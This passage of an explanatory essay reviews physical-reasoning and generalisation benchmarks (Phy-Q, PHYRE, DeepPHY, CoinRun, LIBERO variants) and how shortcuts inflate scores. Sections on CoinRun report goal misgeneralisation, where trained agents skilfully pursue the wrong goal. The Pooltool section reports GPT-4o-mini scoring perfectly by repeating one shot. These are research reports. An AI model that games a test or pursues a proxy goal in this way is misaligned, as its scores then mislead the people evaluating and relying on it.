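### Should the test guarantee a familiar rule?

Xue and colleagues' main objection to PHYRE is that its cross-template test may require a physical rule that never came up in training. For example, if all the training puzzles involve knocking a ball off a ledge and a test puzzle requires propping up a falling bar, an agent may fail because it is bad at physical reasoning or because the split happened to leave the needed rule out of training. Phy-Q rules out the second explanation by taking training and test templates from the same scenario.

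PHYRE scores differ widely between divisions of the puzzles, as one would expect if the objection were right, but this does not prove it. PHYRE does not sort its templates by the rule they require, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the hardest groups involved an unfamiliar rule.

PHYRE can also be reasonably defended. Its designers point out that all the puzzles share the same physics, and they let agents experiment with the simulator as much as they like during training. An agent that had learned how gravity and collisions work could, in principle, work out a trick it had never seen. On this view, a puzzle that requires an unfamiliar trick is a fair test of whether the agent understands the physics, and the test would be less interesting if every trick were guaranteed to be familiar.

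Which design is better depends on what the tester wants to learn. An agent that fails Phy-Q's broad test had the chance to learn the rule but did not carry it over to the new layouts. An agent that passes has shown only that it can reuse a rule. A pass on PHYRE's cross-template test could mean more, because the agent may have had to find a new trick, but it could also mean that the held-out templates resembled the training ones. Phy-Q therefore seems better for diagnosing what is wrong with an agent, though it gives weaker evidence of how an agent would cope with something unforeseen.

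A test can be hard even when its rule is familiar. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), researchers trained a model on single tasks involving blocks, such as judging stability. What the model learned carried over slightly to different tasks with the same kind of scene, and less well to the same task with a different kind of scene. The second case is closer to what Phy-Q tests.

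A stricter test could hold out a whole scenario, such as bouncing, during training. Phy-Q's collection allows this, but the agent might then face a rule it had never practised, which would make a failure as hard to interpret as in PHYRE.

### Is there a shortcut that fits the training templates?

Tests of broad generalisation can differ in how much an agent has to work out for itself. By Chollet's measure of generalisation difficulty, this depends on whether the simplest program that solves all the training levels also solves the test levels. In Phy-Q, it does in some scenarios but not in others.

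In the scenario where one hit destroys the pig, the difficulty must be close to zero. The training templates require low shots, high shots and shots of a particular strength, while the test templates can be solved with either a low or a high shot. A program that can hit the pig in all the training levels therefore has little left to learn for the test levels.

The scenario about relative height is more demanding. In one training template, the player has to topple a square block that sits on the taller of two supports. In the other, the player has to hit the tallest block to start a chain of falling blocks. The rule "go for the tall one" would work in both. It fails in one of the test templates, where the block on the taller support cannot fall through the gap to the pig, so the player has to topple the one on the shorter support. The official rule, which is to move objects of the correct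 height, still covers this template, but it is so general that an agent could learn a rule that works in both training templates and still fail here.

The scenario about relative width has a similar trap. In one training template, the bird has to go through the wider opening, which is at the bottom. In one test template, the wider opening is at the top, so an agent that had learned to aim low would miss.

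Agents are more likely to learn shortcuts when there are few training templates, as when a platform game has few training levels, because a separate trick for each can take fewer bits than a general rule. Phy-Q's scenarios each have between one and four training templates, so separate tricks may often be shorter than a general rule. Adding levels from the same templates would do little to change this if each trick already works on every level of its template.

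*Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) reports a possible case of this in PHYRE. The researchers trained a model on all 25 one-ball templates to predict how objects move. Collisions work the same way in every template, so they hoped the model would apply what it learned about them everywhere. But its accuracy varied between templates. They suspect it tied collisions to particular layouts because PHYRE's objects appear in relatively few arrangements.

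Adding many more templates would make such shortcuts less useful, but it would also change the level of generalisation the test measures. If a program generated hundreds of varied rolling templates, an agent could train on most of them, and a held-out template would be another sample from a familiar distribution. By Chollet's definition, the test would then measure local generalisation, even though it held out whole templates.

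### How Phy-Q's broad test compares with Chollet's definition

Phy-Q's broad test is narrower than Chollet's idea of broad generalisation, which he illustrates with whole fields of activity, such as driving or housework. Each broad test in Phy-Q covers one physical rule in one game, and the slingshot, the types of object and the goal never change. Chollet classes new levels of a game as a local test, so both of Phy-Q's tests would be local by that standard alone.

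That verdict would be too harsh on the harder scenarios. A template that reverses which block the player should choose is a bigger change than moving a platform, and it meets Chollet's minimum requirement for a variant if the simplest training solution fails on it. Chollet also saw a weakness in tests generated entirely by a program, because a developer can work out how the program makes its puzzles and solve them all at once. Phy-Q avoids part of this weakness because its program only varies templates that people designed individually.

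Phy-Q also departs from Chollet's definition, under which the agent's developers should not know the test tasks. Xue, Pinto and Gamage have put the benchmark online, and the paper shows all 75 templates and lists which ones are for testing. A developer can study the test templates, write a strategy for each, or generate extra levels from them for training. Publishing the templates lets other researchers repeat the experiments, but a new agent's score shows developer-aware generalisation only if its developers have not looked at the test templates.

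In the original experiments, Xue and colleagues trained the learning agents on a benchmark they had designed, so the broad test was new to those agents but not to their developers. They also tested hand-written agents from an annual Angry Birds competition. The Phy-Q levels were new to both these agents and their developers, although the developers had designed their strategies for the same game.

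Phy-Q's scoring also differs from Chollet's proposal, which bases the score on how much practice an agent needs. Phy-Q's learning agents stop learning before the test and get one try at each level. PHYRE is closer to his proposal in this respect, because it counts attempts and lets an agent learn during the test.

One way to move Phy-Q towards unforeseen situations is to change the game itself. *NovPhy* (2023), another Angry Birds benchmark, does this by introducing novelties into physical scenarios. An agent must then cope with a change in its familiar surroundings as well as a new arrangement of blocks. But NovPhy's designers also chose its novelties in advance, so a developer who studied them could prepare an agent for each one.

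## What Phy-Q found, and how its score works

*Phy-Q* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) compared four learning agents, four hand-written agents, an agent that shoots at random, and 20 human volunteers. The learning agents beat every other program on new levels from templates they had practised, but on new templates they did worse than hand-written agents that had won Angry Birds competitions. The learning agents were small neural networks from an early generation, so these results are weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

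### The agents and how they played

Like the best of PHYRE's original agents, all four learning agents were deep Q-networks, which rate each possible move. They chose from 180 release angles, always with the slingshot fully stretched. Their only reward in training was 1 for passing a level and 0 for failing. When tested, they had one try at each level and took the shot they rated highest.

Two of the agents had a standard design. The other two also had a relational module, meant to help them learn how objects relate to each other and apply this to new templates. One agent of each design saw screenshots, and the other received a symbolic map of the object type at each position. Xue and colleagues also tried two other popular learning methods, PPO and A2C, but left them out of the results because neither found a good strategy in a reasonable time.

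The hand-written agents came from AIBIRDS, the annual Angry Birds competition. Three had each won it twice: Datalab (2014 and 2015), Bambirds (2016 and 2019) and Eagle's Wing (2017 and 2018). These three choose between strategies their developers programmed, such as knocking out the block that supports a heavy object. The fourth, Pig Shooter, picks a pig at random and fires straight at it. The four had no training phase and played the same test levels as the networks. Because their choices are partly random, the researchers averaged each agent's results over five attempts per level, or 50 for Pig Shooter.

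### The reversal between the two tests

The table gives average pass rates in per cent. The local figures are averages over all 75 templates, and the broad figures are averages over the 15 scenarios, using only the test templates.

| Player | Local test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, symbolic map | 33.5 | 12.1 |
| Relational network, symbolic map | 32.2 | 14.1 |
| Standard network, screenshots | 24.9 | 10.0 |
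| Relational network, screenshots | 23.9 | 9.0 |
| Bambirds | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| Datalab | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| Eagle's Wing | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Pig Shooter | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Random agent | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Human volunteers | – | 82.9 |

The networks passed about twice as many levels as the former champions on the local test, but all four did worse than all three champions on the broad test. Xue and colleagues write that the networks did worse than every hand-written agent, but in their figures the relational network with the symbolic map beat one of those agents, Pig Shooter, by 14.1 to 12.8 per cent.

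What the networks had learned in training was much less useful on the new templates. Harder levels do not seem to explain why the networks did worse on the broad test, because the random agent and all four hand-written agents did slightly better on it than on the local one. If anything, the test templates were a little easier than average for agents that had not trained.

The relational module gave no consistent benefit. On the broad test, it raised the pass rate by two points with the symbolic map and lowered it by one point with screenshots. The symbolic map helped more, adding more than eight points on the local test and two to five on the broad one.

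The champions did best where their developers had anticipated the physics. Datalab and Eagle's Wing both have a rule for rolling round objects, and they had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario. Bambirds analyses how blocks and pigs are positioned relative to each other and prioritises blocks that protect a pig. It led in the scenarios about dropping objects and clearing a path. In Chollet's terms, these agents owed their success to priors, because people who knew the game wrote the rules for them. Their results show that such rules can work on unfamiliar levels.

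### How people did

Each volunteer played 32 levels, four from the scenario about birds' special powers and two from each of the others. They had up to five attempts per level and solved almost all the levels. On average, they spent 23.73 seconds thinking per level, counting the time before the first shot of each attempt.

People found some scenarios much harder than others. Their pass rate was lowest in the scenario about "non-greedy" actions, where taking the obvious shot first hits the most pigs but makes the level impossible to finish. They thought longest about the timing scenario and still had their second-lowest pass rate there. In the scenario about relative weight, they were the most likely to fail all five attempts, although they spent only an average amount of time thinking. Xue and colleagues suspect that some volunteers acted on a mistaken first impression.

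The human pass rate of 82.9 per cent is essentially the average number of attempts on another scale, not the share of levels that people solved. Xue and colleagues gave a volunteer 1 point for solving a level at the first attempt, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0.2 at the fifth, and nothing for an unsolved level. The volunteers' average of 1.86 attempts per level converts to (6 − 1.86) / 5, or about 0.83.

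The agents got no such credit for succeeding later. A hand-written agent that passed a level in one of its five attempts scored 0.2 for that level, whichever attempt succeeded. This puts the agents at a disadvantage. If Eagle's Wing had a 20 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every level, it would score about 46 per cent under the human rule. If it instead passed a fifth of the levels every time and never passed the others, it would still score 20 per cent. The different rules can therefore explain at most 26 points of the 63-point gap between Eagle's Wing and the volunteers.

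The comparison is unequal in other ways too. The volunteers had a lifetime of experience with falling and rolling objects, whereas the networks had to learn about them from a handful of templates. The volunteers could also learn from a failed attempt before trying again. On the other hand, they had not trained on Phy-Q's levels. They also played only a small sample of the levels, but people were still far ahead when Xue and colleagues compared them with agents on the same templates.

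### From pass rates to a Phy-Q score

Xue and colleagues first scored an agent by its plain average over the 15 scenarios. They later replaced this with a formula resembling the one for human IQ, which sets the average person at 100 and makes each standard deviation worth 15 points. A standard deviation measures how much people's results typically differ from the average.

The calculation has two steps. For each scenario, it takes the agent's pass rate, subtracts the human average and divides by the standard deviation of the human pass rates. The average of these values is called Z:

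Z = average over 13 scenarios of (agent's pass rate − human pass rate) / human standard deviation

The calculation then converts Z to a scale on which the average human scores 100 and the random agent scores 0:

Phy-Q score = 100 + Z × 100 / |Z of the random agent|

The scaling factor, 100 / |Z of the random agent|, is 13.58. Each standard deviation is therefore worth 13.58 points, and the random agent must be about 7.4 standard deviations below the human average.

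Bambirds had the highest score of any agent, 14, which is 86 points below the human average. The human standard deviation is 13.58 points, so Bambirds was on average about 6.3 standard deviations below the human mean, and only about one standard deviation better than shooting at random. Its score would correspond to about 5 on an ordinary IQ scale.

The figure can be this extreme because the volunteers performed similarly. Across all scenarios, the random agent's pass rate was about 79 percentage points below theirs. If that gap equals 7.4 standard deviations, a typical standard deviation is roughly 11 percentage points. The score therefore depends on how much the 20 volunteers differed from each other as well as on how well the agent played.

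### How much of the champions' lead came from direct shots

The Phy-Q score is calculated from 13 scenarios. It excludes the two direct-shot scenarios because help with aiming makes them too easy. Pig Shooter, which fires straight at the pig, did exceptionally well on those two. Its strategy rarely works in the other scenarios, so its Phy-Q score is −2, lower than the random agent's.

The broad averages in the table include those two scenarios, which raises the champions' scores. Without them, Eagle's Wing drops from 20.0 to 11.4 per cent and Bambirds from 17.8 to 10.2. These figures imply that Eagle's Wing passed about 76 per cent of the direct-shot levels and Bambirds about 67 per cent. The two scenarios supplied about half of each agent's total.

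The best network may have been ahead of both champions on the other 13 scenarios. This network, the relational one with the symbolic map, averaged 14.1 per cent over all 15. It would have fallen behind Eagle's Wing on the 13 only if it passed more than about 32 per cent of the direct-shot levels, and behind Bambirds only if it passed more than about 39 per cent. It may well have passed that many, since these are the easiest levels for anyone who can aim. But the champions' overall lead of four to six points is poor evidence that they were better at reasoning about physics.

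The networks' drop between the two tests is much better supported. The direct-shot scenarios make up two fifteenths of each average, so even a fall from 100 per cent to zero on them would have lowered an agent's average by only 13.3 points. All four networks fell by more, between 14.9 and 21.4 points, so they must also have done worse in scenarios that require the player to roll, drop or topple something.

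### Why two networks outscored a former champion

Datalab had a Phy-Q score of 7. Two networks scored higher, the relational one with the symbolic map and the standard one with screenshots, although Datalab had a higher plain average than both. The standard network passed 10.0 per cent of levels, compared with 18.8 per cent for Datalab.

Part of the explanation is that Datalab no longer gets credit for direct shots. The rest must come from the way the formula weights the scenarios. Xue and colleagues attribute the new order to the agents' positions relative to human performance, but the human average itself cancels out when two agents are compared. The difference between their scores is:

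13.58 × average over 13 scenarios of (difference in pass rates / human standard deviation)

A success therefore counts for more in scenarios where people's scores varied less. Suppose the human standard deviation is 5 points in one scenario and 25 in another. An agent that passes 10 per cent of the levels in the first scenario and none in the second gains 2 standard deviations. An agent that passes none in the first and 30 per cent in the second gains only 1.2, although it passes three times as many levels.

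A reasonable argument for this weighting is that people often perform alike on a scenario because nearly everyone finds it easy, so an agent that fails there lacks something that almost all people have. But the standard deviations are rough estimates, because most scenarios have only two levels. If all 20 volunteers had solved both levels of a scenario at the first attempt, the standard deviation would have been zero and the formula would not have worked. Small differences in score, such as the one between Bambirds' 14 and Eagle's Wing's 12, mean very little.

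Xue and colleagues also checked the score against the 2021 AIBIRDS competition. They had the four hand-written agents play the competition's levels, except levels with unrealistic physics, for 40 plays per agent. Bambirds passed 27 per cent, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20 per cent each, and Pig Shooter none. Eagle's Wing earned more game points than Datalab, so the final order matched the Phy-Q ranking. The plain average over 15 scenarios would have put Eagle's Wing first and Bambirds third.

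The researchers concluded that Phy-Q's levels are representative of the competition's. The match is encouraging, but it rests on four agents and eight levels, and only the game points broke a tie in the middle of the ranking. The check included none of the learning agents, so it cannot show whether the formula ranks them sensibly.

### What the networks' failure can show

Xue and colleagues took the results as further evidence that deep learning agents often exploit accidental patterns in their training data instead of learning, as people do, in a way that generalises. The drop on new templates fits this explanation, but the networks may also have failed for more ordinary reasons.

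The agents had little training. Between updates, ten copies of a network each played ten games, and the researchers stopped after at most 16 updates for a template with 80 training levels. If each update followed one round of play, a network played at most about 1,600 games per template. The agents that used screenshots as input relied on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network that was already fairly small at the time. The researchers also used the same training settings for every template, to discourage people from tuning agents to the benchmark, so better settings might have raised the scores.

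Aiming may also have been a problem. As Xue and colleagues describe them, the networks chose a release angle directly instead of choosing a target for Phy-Q's aiming module. A network could therefore have identified the right object to hit and still missed it on an unfamiliar level. Xue and colleagues also don't mention any way for the networks to choose when to activate a bird's power, although the scenario about powers depends on this.

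The networks also did poorly on the local test. Even the best one failed two thirds of the new levels from a template it had practised. The networks may therefore have failed on new templates because they never learned the rules on the old ones, not because they couldn't transfer them. An agent that passed nearly all the local levels but failed the broad ones would be more convincing evidence of a gap between the two.

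Results from a later benchmark, *I-PHYRE* (2023), come closer to the pattern that Phy-Q's designers described. In its puzzles, the player removes blocks at the right moments so that the remaining objects fall as required. The researchers trained several agents on a basic set of games and then tested them on ten new games with similar structures but different positions and angles. The agents did nearly as well as on the games they had practised. They did worse on sets with distracting blocks, new combinations of elements or several balls, though those games may also be harder in themselves.

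In a 2023 review of the field, Melnik and colleagues considered Phy-Q a comparatively simple setting for reinforcement learning because each level takes only a few shots. Even so, the highest Phy-Q score they reported for any agent was 14.

### Vision-language models on Angry Birds and other physics games

By 2025, researchers were giving physics games to vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept images as well as text. *DeepPHY* includes 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial Angry Birds game. The model receives a screenshot and a list of available birds, and replies with an angle and a power for each shot. It also receives a description of each bird's abilities and is instructed to assume that the game will use them as well as possible, so it does not have to time them.

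The best of 17 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 14 of the 34 levels. A non-expert person passed 22, and random shots passed 6. The models could sometimes hit an exposed pig, but they were bad at predicting chain reactions, such as which block would bring down a tower. On the levels they passed, several models earned about as many stars per level as the person did. The researchers concluded that the models could produce precise shots and mainly lacked the ability to predict reliably what would happen next.

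These figures cannot be compared directly with Phy-Q's pass rates. Random play succeeded on 18 per cent of the commercial levels but only about 4 per cent of Phy-Q's, which suggests that the commercial levels are easier. The commercial levels are also among the best-known puzzle levels, so the models may have read descriptions of their solutions. The human figure is also a weak basis for comparison if it comes from a single player, as the description suggests.

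A high score can mean little in Pooltool, another game in the collection. In this billiards simulation, the model has 15 attempts to pocket a ball and chooses only the speed of the shot and where to strike the cue ball. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every trial by repeating the same medium-speed shot with top spin, which happened to work by about the eighth attempt. Random choices succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and several models that varied their shots did worse.

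The researchers also asked the models to predict the outcome of each action before taking it. This helped a little in simple puzzles but often made results worse in harder ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate in Pooltool fell from 68 to 43 per cent. In some cases, a model correctly described what should happen but chose an action that did not make it happen.

Largely the same team then trained a model to do better. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) combines two models. One proposes actions after seeing a record of its failed attempts at the same puzzle, and the other estimates how likely each action is to succeed. A search procedure mainly explores the most promising actions and then picks one. Neither model's parameters change during the test, so any adaptation has to come from the record of past attempts.

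The system trained on PHYRE and I-PHYRE and then played other games. It solved 93.3 per cent of the puzzles in I-PHYRE, compared with 81.7 per cent for the best model in the 2025 tests. In Pooltool, which it had not trained on, it succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that it learns a game's physics from experience, and note that it more than doubled the score of OpenAI's o3.

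Switching from falling blocks to billiards is a bigger change than any in Phy-Q, so success at billiards could be strong evidence of broad generalisation. But o3 is a poor baseline for this game because it scored 26 per cent, well below random play. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 75 per cent without special training, and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 by playing the same shot every time. The new system beat random play by 23 points, so something useful may have carried over, but Pooltool is a poor test of whether a system understands physics.

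Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Phy-Q's two tests with a vision-language model. DeepPHY does not group its Angry Birds levels into templates or scenarios, so a pass rate on them cannot separate local from broad generalisation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly during 2026, which suggests that the older Angry Birds results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

To rerun Phy-Q on a model, the tester would first have to make some templates familiar to the model by training it on them or showing it solved examples, as with PHYRE. The tester would also need new templates, because the published ones may be in the model's training data.

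## How memorised heuristics pass local tests

An agent can pass a local test without learning the rule the test's designers intended. It may instead have learned a *memorised heuristic*, a shortcut that works on the training tasks and their close variants. Phy-Q's networks did much worse on new templates, as one would expect if they relied on shortcuts, but their scores on familiar templates were too low to prove it. Experiments with platform games and robot arms give clearer evidence because their agents had nearly perfect local scores.

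### Why a shortcut and the intended rule get the same score

Suppose every level of a game has a coin at its right-hand end, and the agent is rewarded for collecting it. The designers want the agent to learn to go to the coin, but an agent that always moves right gets the same reward on every level. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, so it doesn't favour either rule. The agent will tend to learn whichever is easier for its network.

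A local test cannot separate the two rules either, because its levels come from the same distribution. Let R(A, x) be the reward that an agent following rule A earns on instance x. The problem arises when

R(shortcut, x) = R(intended rule, x)

for every instance x that the distribution can produce. The two rules then have the same average reward on every possible training set and test set. A bigger test set gives a more precise average, but it is the same average for both rules.

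A few exceptions in the distribution may not be enough to expose the heuristic. If the coin is not in its usual place in 1 level out of 1,000, a test of 500 levels has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such level. If the test contains one, an agent that always goes right loses at most 0.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) connects such failures to *underspecification*, which means that several patterns explain the training data equally well. Designers then have to supply more information or hope that the network happens to learn the pattern they want.

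Local tests expose cruder memorisation, such as a list of the right moves for each training level, because a shortcut passes only if it works across the whole distribution.

### What more data buys

Chollet's lookup table, which copies the action from the nearest stored situation, is an extreme case of a memorised heuristic. It generalises slightly, since it can handle situations close to the stored ones. Chollet points out that how far it generalises depends only on how similarity between situations is measured, not on how much data the table holds.

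Suppose a robot uses such a table to pick up a bottle (the figures here are invented). Each entry stores a position of the bottle and an arm movement that worked there. The movement still works if the bottle is up to 2 centimetres further left, right, forward or back. On a worktop 60 centimetres square, 225 entries would cover every position, and the robot could pass a test with thousands of new positions. If the bottle can also face in 36 directions, the robot needs 8,100 entries, and if the basket it goes into can be anywhere on the worktop too, it needs about 1.8 million. With enough data the robot can get a perfect score on each version of the test, but every entry still covers only a 4-centimetre square of the worktop, so none of them would work if someone put the bottle on a shelf.

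In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning models worked much like these tables. They could reach any level of skill, but only with a dense sample of the situations they would face, and such a sample is impractical to collect for a task such as driving. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by plain imitation. He accepted that later methods might generalise further.

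Developers can get training data most easily when a program generates a test's levels. Chollet objected that they could run the level generators of tests such as CoinRun themselves and collect as many training levels as they liked.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels this takes. They created CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character.

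They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one on a practically unlimited supply, of which it played about 2 million. Every agent had the same total amount of play. The researchers then measured success on new levels from the same generator and repeated the whole experiment five times. These are the average success rates in per cent for the larger of two networks:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
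|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones, which means that much of what it had learned applied only to the levels it had trained on. With 16,000 training levels, the agent passed 98 per cent of new levels, and the gap almost disappeared. It could not have done this by remembering old levels, so it must have learned something reusable, such as when to jump.

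The number of training levels needed varies between games. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones. The gap shrank to about one percentage point only when agents trained on 64,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing memorisation in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. One of the most effective was to replace some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones during training. This may have helped because a memorised sequence of moves stops working once a random move spoils its timing.

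In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurement on the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, the agents played levels in a fixed order, moving on after each success and starting again from the first level after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, which on its own would have looked like real progress. But when the researchers switched to random sequences of levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. The fixed sequence roughly resembled the standard way of training agents on Atari games at the time.

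### The experiment with the moved coin

Every CoinRun level has its coin at the right-hand end, so agents can still pass with the shortcut of running there. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, many more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap. They then placed the coin at random in reachable parts of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

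Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent would die or get stuck. This matters for the lookup-table comparison because the agent's skill at dodging obstacles carried over to the changed levels, even though its goal did not.

Heading for the wall behind the coin would also have worked in the training levels, so the researchers made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was doing that or simply going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different shortcut. It gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them.

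A raw success rate can hide goal misgeneralisation, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, found that a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small advantage could come just from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester therefore needs to know how often an agent that ignores the coin would collect it anyway.

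More varied training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, even though an agent that kept running right would have lost at most 2 per cent of its training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

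This remedy works better in some games than in others. In one maze experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

The agent in these experiments may not have made a mistake, since nothing in its training showed that the coin mattered more than the direction. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is more correct, because "go to the line" and "go to the yellow object" fit the training equally well. Such an experiment can show which rule an agent has learned, but not that the agent missed something in its data.

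Moving the coin makes CoinRun slightly more than a local test of the original game. A short program could solve the original levels without any procedure for finding the coin, but it would fail many of the changed levels, so they meet Chollet's minimum requirement for a variant. However, the controls and obstacles stay the same, and the changed levels also become a local test if training includes enough randomly placed coins.

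### Robot models that pass LIBERO

Robotics researchers have found similar shortcuts in *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Each task has 50 human demonstrations, and the usual tests cover 40 of the tasks.

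Many models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores mean little because the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. The instructions, scenes, objects and goals are the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore pass by recognising the scene and repeating a movement from the demonstrations, without finding the object or following the instruction.

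When Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the tasks, models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to as low as 0.0 per cent. How far they fell depended heavily on what was changed. The table shows success rates in per cent for three models, averaged over four groups of ten tasks. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces these figures from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
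|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Instruction has new wording | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Scene has new surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Objects swap places | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Task has a new goal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that repeats memorised movements can do well in the first two rows, because the object positions and the goal stay the same. An average over all five changes hides this. OpenVLA averages 52 per cent but solves no tasks in which objects swapped places or the goal changed.

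The models' behaviour also suggests that they were repeating movements. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model could put a bowl on the stove and, separately, turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

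Small displacements caused failures. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and that of π0.5 once it was more than 0.4 units away. According to Singh and Kanjilal, who examined the benchmark's files, these distances are 14 and 28 centimetres.

The scores for new goals are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software normally takes the instruction from a task's file name, which stays the same when the goal changes. A model could therefore receive the old instruction, follow it correctly and still score zero because the software was checking for the new goal. They could not determine which instructions the models on the leaderboard had received. In an independent rerun that they cite, π0.5 achieved the new goal 26 per cent of the time with the new instruction and 4 per cent with the old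 one. The results for swapped objects don't have this problem, because the instruction is supposed to stay the same.

### Moving the camera or the arm

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on LIBERO with seven kinds of change. Several models fell from about 95 per cent to below 30 per cent when the camera moved or the arm started in a different pose. The table shows success rates in per cent for some of the models and changes:

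| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm in a new starting pose | Reworded instruction | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some of the camera changes are large, such as doubling the camera's distance from the scene. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7 per cent with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8 per cent without it.

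Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest effects. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. This result supports the view that the models were ignoring language, and this test avoids LIBERO-PRO's problem with old instructions.

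The structure of the training data helps to explain why models ignore instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that one demonstration contains many pairs of images and movements but only one instruction. If the scene alone identifies the task, a model can imitate the demonstrations accurately without using the instruction. Such a robot relies on a shortcut, like an agent that learns to go right instead of going to the coin.

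The models used what they saw rather than simply replaying movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success dropped to almost zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43 and 67 per cent of the time. Most models coped well with extra objects in the scene, but did much worse when the target object moved. They may have used the images mainly to recognise the scene and guide the final grasp, while relying on memory for the target's rough position.

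### Which changes go beyond a local test

Most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus, such as new lighting and camera angles, are known unknowns, which normally belong in a local test. But a local test also requires densely varied training examples, and LIBERO's demonstrations barely vary. The changed tasks are therefore outside the training distribution, and a model that fails on them could still be good at local generalisation when trained on suitable data.

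| Change from training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Tiny differences in starting positions | Local generalisation |
| Lighting, camera angle, background or object positions | Local generalisation if training varied them widely, otherwise something slightly broader |
| New goals that combine familiar objects and actions | A step towards broad generalisation |
| Different household tasks that the developers did not foresee | Broad generalisation |

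LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus are mostly in the second row. LIBERO-PRO's new goals reach the third row, but LIBERO-PRO limits them by design to what the training data contains. A model could fully pass both benchmarks and still be far from passing the coffee test.

### Whether the improvements of 2026 show wider generalisation

Scores on the changed tasks have risen considerably since Fei and colleagues introduced LIBERO-Plus, when the best existing model scored 69.6 per cent. *Kairos* (2026) compares recent models on the benchmark, and the best totals include 85.7 per cent for π0.5 and 88.0 per cent for ACoT-VLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model, which succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time with the arm in a new starting pose but still had trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

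Part of the rise comes from training on the same kinds of change. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with changes like those in the test and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. Its overall success rate rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

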